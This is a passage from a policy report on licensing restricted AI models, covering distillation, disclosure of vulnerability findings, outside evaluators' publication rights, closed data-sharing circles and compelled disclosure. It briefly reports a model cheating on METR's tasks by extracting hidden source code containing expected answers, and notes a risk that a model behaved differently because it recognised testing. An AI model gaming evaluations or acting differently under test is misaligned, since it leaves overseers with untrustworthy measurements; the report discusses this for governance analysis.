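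OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) place similar restrictions on the software and data that business customers install on their own systems. As of 13 November, customers could not modify, redistribute or sublicense this material, and had to delete every copy when the agreement ended. OpenAI wrote these rules for material that works with its online services, so they aren't a ready-made licence for weights, but two of their details are useful.

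The ban on modification would stop a licensee from fine-tuning a model on its own machines to make it comply with dangerous requests. A licensee that needs to fine-tune the model would have to ask for an exception. The terms also let customers install the material on private cloud infrastructure, where another company may run the hardware. A weights licence should specify whether that counts as sharing, since the cloud company's staff may be able to access the weights.

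#### Redistribution under a flow-down clause

By contrast, the Open RAIL-M licence from BigScience (2022) lets anyone pass the weights on if they bind recipients to the same use restrictions, give them a copy of the licence and mark any files they have changed. It adapts BLOOM's flow-down licence for use with other models.

Open RAIL-M's definition of "Distribution" includes offering the model as a hosted service, such as through "API-based or web access". Under a narrower definition, a company could keep the model on its own server, let anyone query it, and claim that it had distributed nothing. Under Open RAIL-M, that company must require its users to follow the same restrictions.

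A licensor that wants to forbid onward sharing can borrow this definition and turn the permission into a ban. It should be more careful with the rest of the licence, which would be a poor fit for a dangerous model:

- BigScience defines third parties as those not under common control with the licensee or licensor, so a firm can give the file to a sister company without distributing it.
- The licence is perpetual and irrevocable. The licensor reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it can't do so remotely if the file is running on a computer with no connection to it.
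- The list of 13 forbidden uses doesn't specifically mention malware or biological weapons. Its ban on illegal use would cover most attacks, but not lending an exploit-writing model to someone the licensor has never checked.

Flow-down also gets weaker with each transfer. By the fifth, the licensor may not know who has the file, and one careless recipient can pass it on without the terms. The next person hasn't agreed to anything, and copyright law may not restrict them either. This is tolerable under Open RAIL-M, which is meant to let everyone have the model, but if it happens even once it defeats the purpose of a conditional-access licence.

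#### What studies of these licences found

Licences with behavioural-use clauses spread quickly on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found 41,700 collections of model files under responsible AI licences in January 2024, and another 3,566 under Meta's similar licence for Llama 2. One of the four developers they interviewed who had chosen such licences said their team lacked the expertise and resources to draft one, which helps explain why so many developers copy existing wording.

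*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey from a year later, examined 1.7 million models on the same site, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Behavioural-use licences accounted for 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences for 61.5%, apparently as shares of the licensed models. That would put nearly 79,000 models under behavioural-use licences, well above the 2024 total. But these licences' share had been over 20% around the end of 2023. If the two studies counted in the same way, the number of developers using these licences rose while the proportion fell.

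The later study also analysed 308 licences that developers made with the researchers' online tool. All banned use for weapons or warfare, because the tool made that clause compulsory. Only 19% included the optional ban on generating malware. Developers of dangerous cyber models therefore can't assume that a standard template covers their main concern.

McDuff and colleagues say the tools for tracking whether users obey these licences are "severely lacking". A scanner can detect a licensed model in a project, but it is much less able to detect how people use the model. Small developers have the most trouble because they can't afford to investigate. The researchers suggest hiding fingerprints in models and watermarking their outputs, and acknowledge that courts haven't tested the clauses. They favour behavioural-use licences, and several helped develop them, which makes their pessimism about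 tracking more convincing.

A no-sharing rule is somewhat easier to police than a list of forbidden uses. If the licensor gives each licensee a slightly different copy of the weights, it can trace a leaked copy to the licensee who received it, but only once it can inspect the leaked file. Meta's LLaMA weights, which leaked in 2023, were easy to spot because people posted them publicly, but a copy on a private server could go unnoticed for years.

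### Models trained on outputs

Distillation, or training a second model on the restricted model's answers, can pass on a capability without anyone sharing a login or a file. The second model usually learns more from answers that include the working than from conclusions alone. It tends to learn only what the questions covered, so it may be good at finding flaws in payment terminals and poor at everything else, which is enough for an attacker targeting payment terminals.

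Someone may train a model on a restricted model's answers without ever having used the restricted model. Suppose the testing firm saves 40,000 answers about payment terminals and gives them to a university as a research dataset. The university trains an open model on them and publishes the weights. The firm could argue that it shared only outputs, which OpenAI assigns to its customers, and that nobody outside the firm had access to the restricted model.

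#### What anti-distillation terms cover

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers restricts distillation in two ways. Customers may not use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, and the ban on reverse engineering includes "model extraction or stealing attacks". The agreement makes exceptions for OpenAI's own tuning service, and for models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute them. OpenAI's consumer terms, which took effect in January 2026, also forbid users from extracting outputs automatically or using them to develop competing models.

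The word "compete" makes the restriction too narrow for safety purposes. A small model that writes exploits for one brand of terminal may not compete with anything OpenAI sells, particularly if the firm gives it away, but it could still be dangerous. A conditional-access licence should ban training on restricted outputs whether or not the resulting model is a commercial rival. It can keep an exception like OpenAI's for classifiers, so that a bank can train a filter to sort security alerts by urgency.

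The ban on training also has to apply to outputs that the licensee passes on. In the university example, the firm trained nothing, so a clause that forbids only training by the licensee would not cover what it did. The licence should stop the firm from supplying restricted outputs for training, and limit how many it can give to any one recipient without approval. An ordinary test report for the bank would fall well within that limit.

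If someone trains a model in breach of these terms, the licensor will want that model deleted. BigScience's definition of a derivative includes a model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. Open RAIL-M uses this definition to apply its use restrictions to derivatives. A stricter licence could use it to require the licensee to disable the new model and delete its weights. That requirement wouldn't bind the university unless it had agreed to the terms.

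#### Anthropic's allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. The companies did not immediately respond to news organisations' requests for comment. The attribution is based on Anthropic's own investigation, and Anthropic has both a commercial and a safety interest in the matter.

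Limits on individual accounts don't stop distillation, because it can be spread across many accounts. The figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary developer could easily exceed in a month. Vetting and seat limits make this method much harder. Even if all 75 users in a Red Team Access organisation sent 700 requests each, they would produce only about 52,000 exchanges.

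That could still be enough to train a narrow model, and a vetted firm has less need for fake accounts because bulk security work is part of its business. The licensor could ask for an explanation when a licensee's requests are unusually systematic, for example when it works through every type of flaw in turn and asks for full reasoning each time. A firm building a test suite might have good reasons to do this, so the licensor should ask about an unusual pattern before suspending access.

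### A joint venture whose partner leaves

Suppose a licensor lets the testing firm fine-tune a restricted cyber model on the licensor's servers, for a joint venture with a company that makes payment terminals. The firm and the terminal maker set up a new company and take half the shares each. The terminal maker supplies 3,000 reports of past flaws as training examples, and six of its engineers use the tuned model. A year later, the terminal maker sells its shares to the firm and leaves the venture.

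The parties should have settled at the start who the licensee was. If it was the firm, the joint venture might have tried to use the firm's account as an affiliate. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows this for ordinary services, but it defines an affiliate by control, and neither owner obviously controls a joint venture they hold in equal shares. It would be safer for the licensor to approve the joint venture in its own right and the six engineers by name.

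#### The accounts and the tuned model

On the day of the exit, the joint venture has to remove the engineers' accounts and replace any keys they could have copied. It doesn't have to recover the tuned model, which never left the licensor's servers. The terminal maker may ask to keep using the model because it was trained on the terminal maker's reports, but the terminal maker would need its own licence. It can't take over part of the existing licence if the base contract limits transfers as OpenAI's does.

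#### The training examples

The 3,000 original reports belonged to the terminal maker before the venture began, so it can take them when it leaves. The joint venture may have used the restricted model to turn them into pairs of questions and answers. Those pairs are partly the model's outputs, and sharing them with the terminal maker would give it a ready-made dataset for distillation.

The terminal maker might also insist that the joint venture stop using its reports. Deleting the files is easy, but nobody can reliably remove what the tuned model has learned from them. The joint venture would need the terminal maker's permission to keep the model, or have to delete it and train a new one on the remaining examples. Retraining on OpenAI's self-serve platform would not be possible after 6 January 2027. The joint venture agreement should therefore give the venture a continuing right to use the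 tuned model, whichever party leaves.

#### The results

The terminal maker needs the findings about its own products so that it can fix them. It doesn't need to train a model on them, but it never signed the licence and may see no reason not to. The firm should have obtained a written promise from it before the first engineer logged in, covering training, confidentiality and the return of restricted material. That promise should name the licensor as someone who can enforce it, because the firm might not want to sue a former partner.

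#### The change of ownership

The sale also changes who controls the joint venture, since the firm now owns all of it. Under the model clause's rule on changes of control, the joint venture's access would stop that day unless the licensor agreed in writing to continue it. This would be odd when the licensor already knows the remaining owner. The joint venture could ask the licensor to consent in advance to any sale between its two owners, provided the licensor has vetted the buyer and its approval of the buyer is still current.

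#### If the joint venture had the weights

The terminal maker's exit is much harder to manage if the licensor delivered the weights as a file. The engineers may have copied the file to the terminal maker's own machines, tuned it and backed it up. The licensor can ask a senior officer to certify that the company has deleted every copy and modified version, but it has no reliable way to check. The joint venture can reduce this risk from the start by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting the engineers use them only through a remote connection that blocks downloads. When the terminal maker leaves, the joint venture can close six accounts and has far less reason to search another company's servers for copies.

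## Applying the restriction to shared evaluations, findings and data

Even a licensee that protects its login and never receives the weights will have material that other people want. Suppose the testing firm uses Mythos 5.2 to examine a brand of payment terminal. Afterwards, the firm has a set of test problems, logs of the model attacking the terminal, a success rate, details of two unfixed flaws and a folder of examples that could train another model. The bank, the terminal maker, a university and another AI developer might each have a good reason to ask for some of this.

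It is better to restrict each item according to what it would let an outsider do that they couldn't do already, and what other people would lose if the firm kept it private. A single confidentiality clause covering everything would be easy to write, but it would restrict an evaluation's success rate as tightly as its attack logs.

### What each kind of material gives an outsider

#### Test questions and answers

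Developers and outside evaluators test a model's knowledge of biology with questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. The answers may be more dangerous than the questions, because they give an amateur a solution that an expert has checked. Secrecy also keeps the test useful. If the test reaches the web, a developer may train on it without noticing, and its next model will score well because the answers were in its training data.

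If a licence stops licensees from sharing test questions, outsiders can't judge whether the questions test anything dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing an example question with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, removed. The Forum, whose members are six large AI developers, would generally show private datasets only to developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision. One question shows little about a test of several hundred, so a licence could also let an independent expert read the whole set and publish an opinion on it.

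#### Transcripts of successful misuse

A transcript of successful misuse contains both the dangerous answer and the prompt that got past the model's safeguards (a jailbreak). Anyone who can use the same model may be able to get the answer again with that prompt, so deleting the answer isn't enough. The Forum therefore recommends keeping the details of a specific weakness among those who can act on it, such as the developer and the evaluator. They can share the details more widely after a fix, or after a set time such as 12 months.

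Restricting who can see a jailbreak finding protects the public from one model's weakness but may leave other models exposed, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. The Forum compromises by letting trusted experts know that a weakness exists without naming the model or the method. That is enough to make another developer look for the problem, though probably not enough for them to find it quickly.

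#### Scores

Scores help attackers less than any other shared material, and they are often the most useful to the public. The main exception is a result showing that a particular model is both good at producing harmful information and badly protected. The Forum recommends publishing results from public benchmarks in full and summarising results from private tests.

A score can mislead if the evaluator isn't allowed to explain it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the longest software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when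 it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Publishing one of them without the explanation would have been worse than publishing nothing, so a licence that lets evaluators publish scores should also let them publish the method and its known faults.

The Forum suggests that evaluators may keep most details private when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, and notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks the dangerous capability. Keeping recipes and exploits private is sensible, but this approach means that the public learns least about the most dangerous models. At the least, the overall risk level should always be public.

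#### Vulnerabilities and training data

People at risk from a software flaw can't protect themselves until they know about it, but an early report can also help attackers. Secrecy is therefore useful for a few weeks while the maker prepares a fix, but harmful if it lasts much longer.

Training data stays useful for years, because a recipient can use it to improve one model after another. The Forum recommends that developers keep private the data they used to make a model better at a biology benchmark. This has a drawback for medicine, because data that helps a model predict how a virus evades immunity could also help researchers design a vaccine.

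### How Project Glasswing changed its confidentiality terms

Anthropic revised its rule on sharing vulnerabilities about six weeks after announcing Project Glasswing. The first partners had agreed to confidentiality terms when they received Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners originally sent their findings to Anthropic but not to other defenders. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic had planned to share the findings itself, which could have created a bottleneck.

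In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement in Glasswing and could share findings, best practices, tools and code at their own discretion. Reuters reporter Juby Babu, in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, lists the permitted recipients as security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Partners must still follow responsible disclosure, the convention of giving a software maker time to fix a flaw and withholding details that would help attackers.

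#### The letter and the disputed NDA

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, had asked for this change in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) reproduces the letter in full. He wrote that partners had been required to sign a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from sharing any information about critical flaws with other organisations. "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others," he argued. He gave the example of a large hospital that uses Mythos to find a flaw and wants to alert smaller hospitals running similar software.

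An Anthropic spokesperson gave Reuters a different account, saying that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" but that partners had asked for confidentiality protections, which were included in the agreements they signed. Partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings, and they worried that attackers would target them.

A confidentiality term inside a larger agreement binds a partner just as firmly as a separate NDA, so Anthropic's denial is about which document contained the restriction, not whether there was one. The two accounts disagree about who the restriction was for. If partners wanted to protect their own findings, the agreement only had to stop Anthropic and the other partners from revealing them, and could have left each partner free to reveal its own.

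It is also unclear how much the letter influenced Anthropic. Gottheimer's office presents the change as a response to the letter, but the news site Quartz reports that he sent it on 18 May, after Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new rule. He may have raised his concerns earlier, and he wasn't the only critic. The Next Web reports that financial regulators had been pressing privately for wider sharing.

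#### What wider sharing achieved

Some of the benefit reached organisations that had no access to Mythos. Quartz reports that large US banks were passing findings to community and regional banks outside the programme. This is close to what Gottheimer's letter asked for, and the large banks didn't have to share their access to do it.

The change did not satisfy critics who object that a few dozen organisations see the model's results first and decide what to pass on. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* how much organisations with few resources would benefit, given that critical infrastructure is very hard to patch. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck. A small hospital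 with one IT technician may not be much safer after receiving forty warnings.

### Separating warnings from access

A licence can tightly restrict sharing access while leaving licensees almost free to share warnings. If the testing firm tells a hospital that its payment terminals have a flaw and should be disconnected from the main network, the hospital is safer but still can't find new flaws. Lending the hospital the firm's login would let it look for flaws in anything.

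The permission to share "tools or code" is harder to fit into this distinction. A script that checks whether a terminal has the flaw is part of a useful warning, but a program that sends other people's code to Mythos through the firm's key gives them access to the model, even if the firm calls it a tool. Anthropic was more cautious in June with the tools it had built for Glasswing partners, which it offered to trusted security teams on request. A licence should therefore let licensees share tools only if the tools work without the restricted model and don't contain a working attack.

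The model clause given earlier lets a licensee deliver reviewed results "subject to Clause [X] on findings and data". For vulnerabilities, Clause [X] could read:

> The Licensee does not need the Licensor's consent to warn anyone a vulnerability puts at risk. The Licensee must first report the vulnerability to whoever maintains the affected product. Until a fix is available, or [90] days after that report, the warning may contain only what recipients need to protect themselves. If attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, the Licensee may send that warning at the same time as the report. The Licensee needs the Licensor's written consent to share working exploit code with anyone except the maintainer.

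Ninety days is a common disclosure deadline in the security industry, but a maker of medical devices or power equipment may need longer. OpenAI's disclosure policy avoids a fixed period for flaws the company finds itself. OpenAI may publish when the vendor agrees or when there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. That flexibility suits a company deciding for itself, but a fixed deadline is safer in a licence because without one a slow vendor could keep the licensee silent indefinitely.

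The clause removes only the licensor's objection to the firm telling others about a flaw. If the flaw is in the bank's own software, the firm probably owes the bank a separate duty of confidence and needs its permission to tell anyone else. If it is in a terminal that thousands of shops use, the firm should have agreed with the bank before the test that it could warn the manufacturer.

### What outside evaluators may publish

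An evaluator needs deeper access than an ordinary customer, and then has to tell the public what it found. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). The agreement has to stop METR from passing any of this on, but it shouldn't let OpenAI decide what METR concludes.

#### Approval before publication

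METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential information and not change its conclusions. METR says it didn't change any conclusions or soften its tone, and that it could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

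The review of an earlier METR report, on GPT-5, for example, removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report, according to Lucas Sato of METR. He said none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, though, and a developer facing a damaging report might use its rights differently.

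#### Publication without approval

METR secured better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a wider study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. They could decide what non-public information of theirs METR disclosed, but had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

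The companies kept other forms of influence. Any of them could leave the study before approving information for the report, and METR would not announce it. They could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. The right to leave silently seems the most damaging of these terms, because a company that expected a bad result could withdraw without readers knowing.

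A third arrangement lets an outside evaluator check material that is withheld from the public. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report by Anthropic on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers, and commented on the redactions in the public version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also criticised parts of Anthropic's reasoning, and warned that the model might have behaved differently because it could tell it was being tested.

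#### Confidentiality and independence

Confidentiality can affect what evaluators say even when nobody reviews their work. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels, gives each unreleased model an animal codename and tells staff not to use non-public knowledge when commenting on developers. Staff also try not to confirm that they lack access to a model, since this could reveal which models they can access. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they often leave the people who know most about a developer least free to correct it in public.

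Payment is another possible source of pressure. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens to use them. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still depends on access to do its next evaluation.

OpenAI argues that outside assessors add rigour and protect it from confirming its own beliefs, and it has publicly described its confidentiality and publication terms for them. What evaluators should share "remains an open question", according to a discussion summarised by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission sought experts for a workshop planned for July on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be under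 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

An evaluator negotiating its own terms should ask for five things:

- The developer may remove confidential or hazardous details, but not conclusions.
- The developer has a fixed time to object, such as 14 days, after which the evaluator may publish.
- The evaluator may say that it has redacted something, and whether that changes its conclusions.
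- The evaluator may name every company that started the process, including any that left.
- The developer may not withdraw access because it dislikes a result.

In return, the developer can reasonably demand strong security. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its systems. The key gave access to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A stolen key to a model without safeguards would be much more serious.

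### Sharing within a closed circle

Closed-circle sharing lets approved members share material with one another and nobody else. It is meant for material that is too dangerous to publish but too useful for one organisation to keep to itself.

#### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all of the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a developer's systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Only members could receive this information.

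The agreement restricts how members use the information as well as who gets it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including evaluations, safeguards, incident response and safety research. A member may use a shared jailbreak to create training examples that teach its model to refuse, but not to make a rival product more capable. This limit is hard to enforce because an engineer who learns how another company's model became good at finding software flaws can't forget it when she returns to her ordinary work.

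Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in cybersecurity and biology. The Forum reports concrete safety improvements but gives few details, so outsiders can't easily judge how much members share.

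The group's small size makes trust easier, but it excludes xAI and the Chinese developers, whose models may have the same weaknesses. In May 2026 the Forum was still working to include other frontier companies and exploring how to share information with governments. Widening the group would protect more models, but each new member could leak a jailbreak.

#### GISAID

Biologists have been sharing data within closed groups for much longer. GISAID, a database of virus sequences, opened in 2008 after some countries became reluctant to share bird flu data. They feared that foreign scientists would publish first and that companies would sell them vaccines developed from their own samples. GISAID offered them a way to share the data without publishing it openly.

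To use GISAID, a researcher registers under their real name and accepts its access agreement. GISAID then gives them a personal login to search and download sequences. They may share the sequences only with other registered users. They may publish their analysis, but they must credit the laboratories that supplied the data and make an effort to collaborate with them. GISAID can withdraw access from anyone who breaks these rules.

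Under this restriction, laboratories uploaded more than 15 million coronavirus sequences during the COVID-19 pandemic, including many they might not have put in an open database. Critics objected that the ban on redistributing data made published work harder to check, since a paper could list the sequences but not include them. In 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking laboratories to use fully open databases as well.

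The most serious criticism of GISAID was about how it enforced its rules. In March 2023 an international group found sequences from the Huanan market in Wuhan that Chinese scientists had uploaded, and published an analysis of them. GISAID suspended the group's access, alleging that it had broken the rules on working with data contributors. The group denied this and said it had offered to collaborate. A *Science* investigation that year also described researchers who had lost access without a clear explanation, and questioned who actually ran the organisation. A closed circle needs rules for its administrator too, including written reasons for a suspension and an appeal to someone who didn't make the decision.

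#### dbGaP

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a stricter circle for human genetic data. Its database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, dbGaP, links people's DNA to their health records, and has both a public section and a controlled one. Access to the controlled section works like this:

1. A senior researcher describes a project and names the datasets it needs.
2. An official at the researcher's institution signs the application too, so the institution is also responsible.
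3. An NIH committee checks that the project fits what the people who gave their DNA consented to.
4. The researcher and institution accept a Data Use Certification. It limits them to the approved project and forbids them to identify participants or give the data to anyone outside the approval.
5. A collaborator at another institution applies separately.
6. The researcher reports each year, tells NIH about any breach within 24 hours, and destroys the data when the project ends.

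GISAID approves a person for the whole database, while dbGaP approves a project for particular datasets. A licensor could copy dbGaP by approving a laboratory to use one set of dangerous biology questions for one evaluation. This approach prevents licensees from collecting everything the group holds, but it makes sharing slower. Researchers have long complained about dbGaP's paperwork and about committees that reach different decisions on similar requests.

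NIH can suspend access, but its rules work partly because other institutions help to enforce them. In 2009 a team at Yale withdrew a published paper because the team had used dbGaP data before an embargo ended. Cleveland State University dismissed a professor in 2022 after NIH concluded that he had misused genetic data in research on race and intelligence. He sued, arguing that the university had punished him for his views. An AI developer can't dismiss a licensee's employee, so there is good reason for the employer to sign the licence as well as the user.

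NIH has also had to change which data it treats as safe to publish. In 2008 researchers showed that they could sometimes tell whether a person had taken part in a genetic study from the study's summary statistics alone. NIH quickly moved such statistics out of public view, then made most of them public again in 2018. A licence for AI material should likewise let the parties tighten or loosen the material's classification as they learn what outsiders can do with it.

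### Tiered access to biological training data

Some developers of biological AI models already leave dangerous data out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect animals and plants when it trained Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA. But anyone can download Evo 2's weights, and in 2025 James Black and colleagues trained the model further on viruses that infect humans and restored some of the missing ability. Leaving data out therefore provides limited protection if others can easily obtain that data and add it back.

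A proposal in *Science* in February 2026 would control biological data by sorting it into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to data that shows how changes in a virus affect traits such as how easily it spreads, because a model trained on it could learn to design a more dangerous virus. Approved researchers would work with the most sensitive data in secure computing environments.

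The case for restricting onward sharing is strongest for new data. Scientists all over the world already have copies of older virus sequences, and a licence can't recall them. But a laboratory that measures thousands of mutations in a new experiment can set the terms before anyone else has a copy.

Critics of tiered access worry that it will slow vaccine research and favour rich institutions that can meet the security requirements. Politics can also determine who gets access. In April 2025 NIH barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its controlled databases, regardless of their record of handling data. A tiered system should set a deadline for access decisions and give smaller laboratories a secure environment so they don't have to build their own.

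Researchers can sometimes get answers without receiving the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies, and Anthropic collected the data and gave them aggregate results to analyse independently. A laboratory with a dangerous dataset could do the same for a vaccine developer. The developer would have to trust the laboratory to run the study properly, so the licence should let a third party check a sample.

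### Default rules for each kind of material

These defaults assume that the licensee has the right to share the material. Personal data and a customer's secrets need separate permission.

| Material | Default sharing rule | When to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | Share only with approved evaluators and developers. Publish a harmless example. | Publish the full set if experts find nothing hazardous in it and the evaluator no longer needs it to be secret. |
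| Transcripts of successful misuse | Send to the developer at once, then to a closed circle of developers whose models may have the same weakness. | Publish an edited version after a fix. |
| Scores and conclusions about risk | Publish, with the method and known faults. The developer may not veto the conclusions. | Delay naming a model if that would direct attackers to an unfixed weakness. |
| Warnings about vulnerabilities | Tell the maintainer first, then anyone at risk. | Warn people at once if attackers are already using the flaw. |
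| Working exploits | Share only with the maintainer. | Share with another vetted defender if the licensor agrees in writing. |
| Tools made with the model | Share if they work without the restricted model and contain no working attack. | Treat a tool that calls the model as access, which needs its own approval. |
| Training data with hazardous content | Approve each project separately, and keep the data in a secure environment. | Move it to a more or less restrictive tier as evidence about the risk changes. |

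## When the law compels a licensee or licensor

A private contract doesn't excuse anyone from obeying a valid order. If a judge orders the testing firm to produce its Mythos logs, the firm can't use its promise to Anthropic to keep them secret as a reason to refuse. It can object, appeal or ask for conditions, but if it ignores the order, the judge can fine it for contempt and, in serious cases, jail the people responsible. Anthropic is in the same position if a government orders it to stop serving a customer.

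Compelled disclosure means handing over information or access because the law requires it, but not every official demand is an order. A police officer who asks for the logs may have no power to insist, and many US agencies must ask a court to enforce their subpoenas before anyone faces a penalty for ignoring them. A firm that hands over its logs just to be helpful has shared them voluntarily, and the licensor can treat that like any other breach.

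### How an order affects the contract

A party that obeys a government order may still have broken its contract. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. Section 264 treats a government order, domestic or foreign, as something the parties assumed would not happen. If obeying the order makes performance impracticable, the law normally excuses the party, unless it was at fault or the contract puts the risk on it. A temporary order usually only suspends the party's duty to perform.

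According to the official comment on section 264, the order doesn't have to be valid, but the party relying on it must have tried in good faith to avoid it where appropriate. So a licensor doesn't have to win in court against the government before cutting off a customer, but it can't use a weak order as an excuse to drop one it no longer wants.

English law excuses non-performance in fewer cases when the order comes from abroad. In *Ralli Bros v Compañia Naviera Sota y Aznar* (1920), English charterers had agreed to pay a Spanish shipowner for carrying jute to Barcelona. Spanish law then capped the price below the agreed rate. The Court of Appeal refused to make the charterers pay the excess, because paying it would have been illegal in Spain, where the contract required payment. In *Kleinwort v Ungarische Baumwolle* (1939), Hungarian debtors who had promised to pay in London had no defence,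 even though Hungarian law forbade the payment.

If an English-law licence requires a US developer to run a model on servers in Virginia, a US order to stop makes performance illegal where it happens, so the developer probably has an excuse. If a London licensee's foreign parent is ordered by its own government to pass on the login, the licensee probably has no excuse, because London is where it performs its promise not to share access.

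Public policy can also make a term unenforceable. Courts won't enforce a promise to conceal a crime or ignore a subpoena, and a term that made the licensee pay damages for obeying a court order would be doubtful for the same reason.

### The usual clause, and where it fails

Most confidentiality agreements let a party disclose material when the law requires it. The disclosing party must notify the other party, give them a chance to object, disclose no more than necessary, and seek a protective order, which is a court order limiting who may see the material and how they may use it. This works well in civil lawsuits, which usually leave the licensor time to hire a lawyer.

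The standard wording deals with documents, but an authority may also demand the use of a restricted model. The model clause given earlier makes an exception for Clause [Y], which could read:

> The Licensee may disclose restricted material, or let a public authority use the Access, only as far as a binding legal requirement compels it. Unless the law forbids it, the Licensee must first send the Licensor a copy of the demand, within 24 hours of receiving it, and allow the Licensor to object. The Licensee must ask for confidential treatment. If the law forbids notice, the Licensee must seek permission to give it where there is a reasonable basis for doing so, and must give it when the ban ends. The Licensee need not delete material while the law requires the Licensee to keep it. Nothing in this licence requires anyone to disobey an order, or restricts a report that the law protects.

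#### Gag orders

The clause is weakest against secret orders. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand certain customer records from communications companies, and can forbid the recipient to tell anyone except its lawyers and the people whose help it needs to comply. In Britain, a company that receives a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 generally can't reveal that the notice exists.

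A licensee can often ask a judge to review a gag order, but a licence shouldn't require the licensee to reveal one indirectly. Some companies publish a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, and withdraw it when one arrives. The law is unsettled on whether withdrawing the statement breaks a gag order, so a licence that required a weekly canary could lead the licensee to commit an offence.

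Limiting what a secret order can obtain is safer. A licensee with short-lived keys, no weights and few stored logs has little to hand over. The licensor also continues to monitor the account, so it may notice unfamiliar use and suspend access under its ordinary rules without any hint from the licensee.

### Who can demand information or access

#### Courts

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material from the other and from outsiders through a process called discovery. A confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent this, but the judge can impose conditions to protect trade secrets.

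The copyright litigation by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI shows how much of people's AI use discovery can expose. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI normally removed such chats within 30 days, and the order affected millions of people who had no part in the case. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers, or API customers with zero-data-retention agreements. The duty to preserve new logs ended, with some exceptions, on 26 September.

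In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search them and hand over only those that involved the publishers' works. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Judge Wang didn't have to choose the least intrusive form of discovery.

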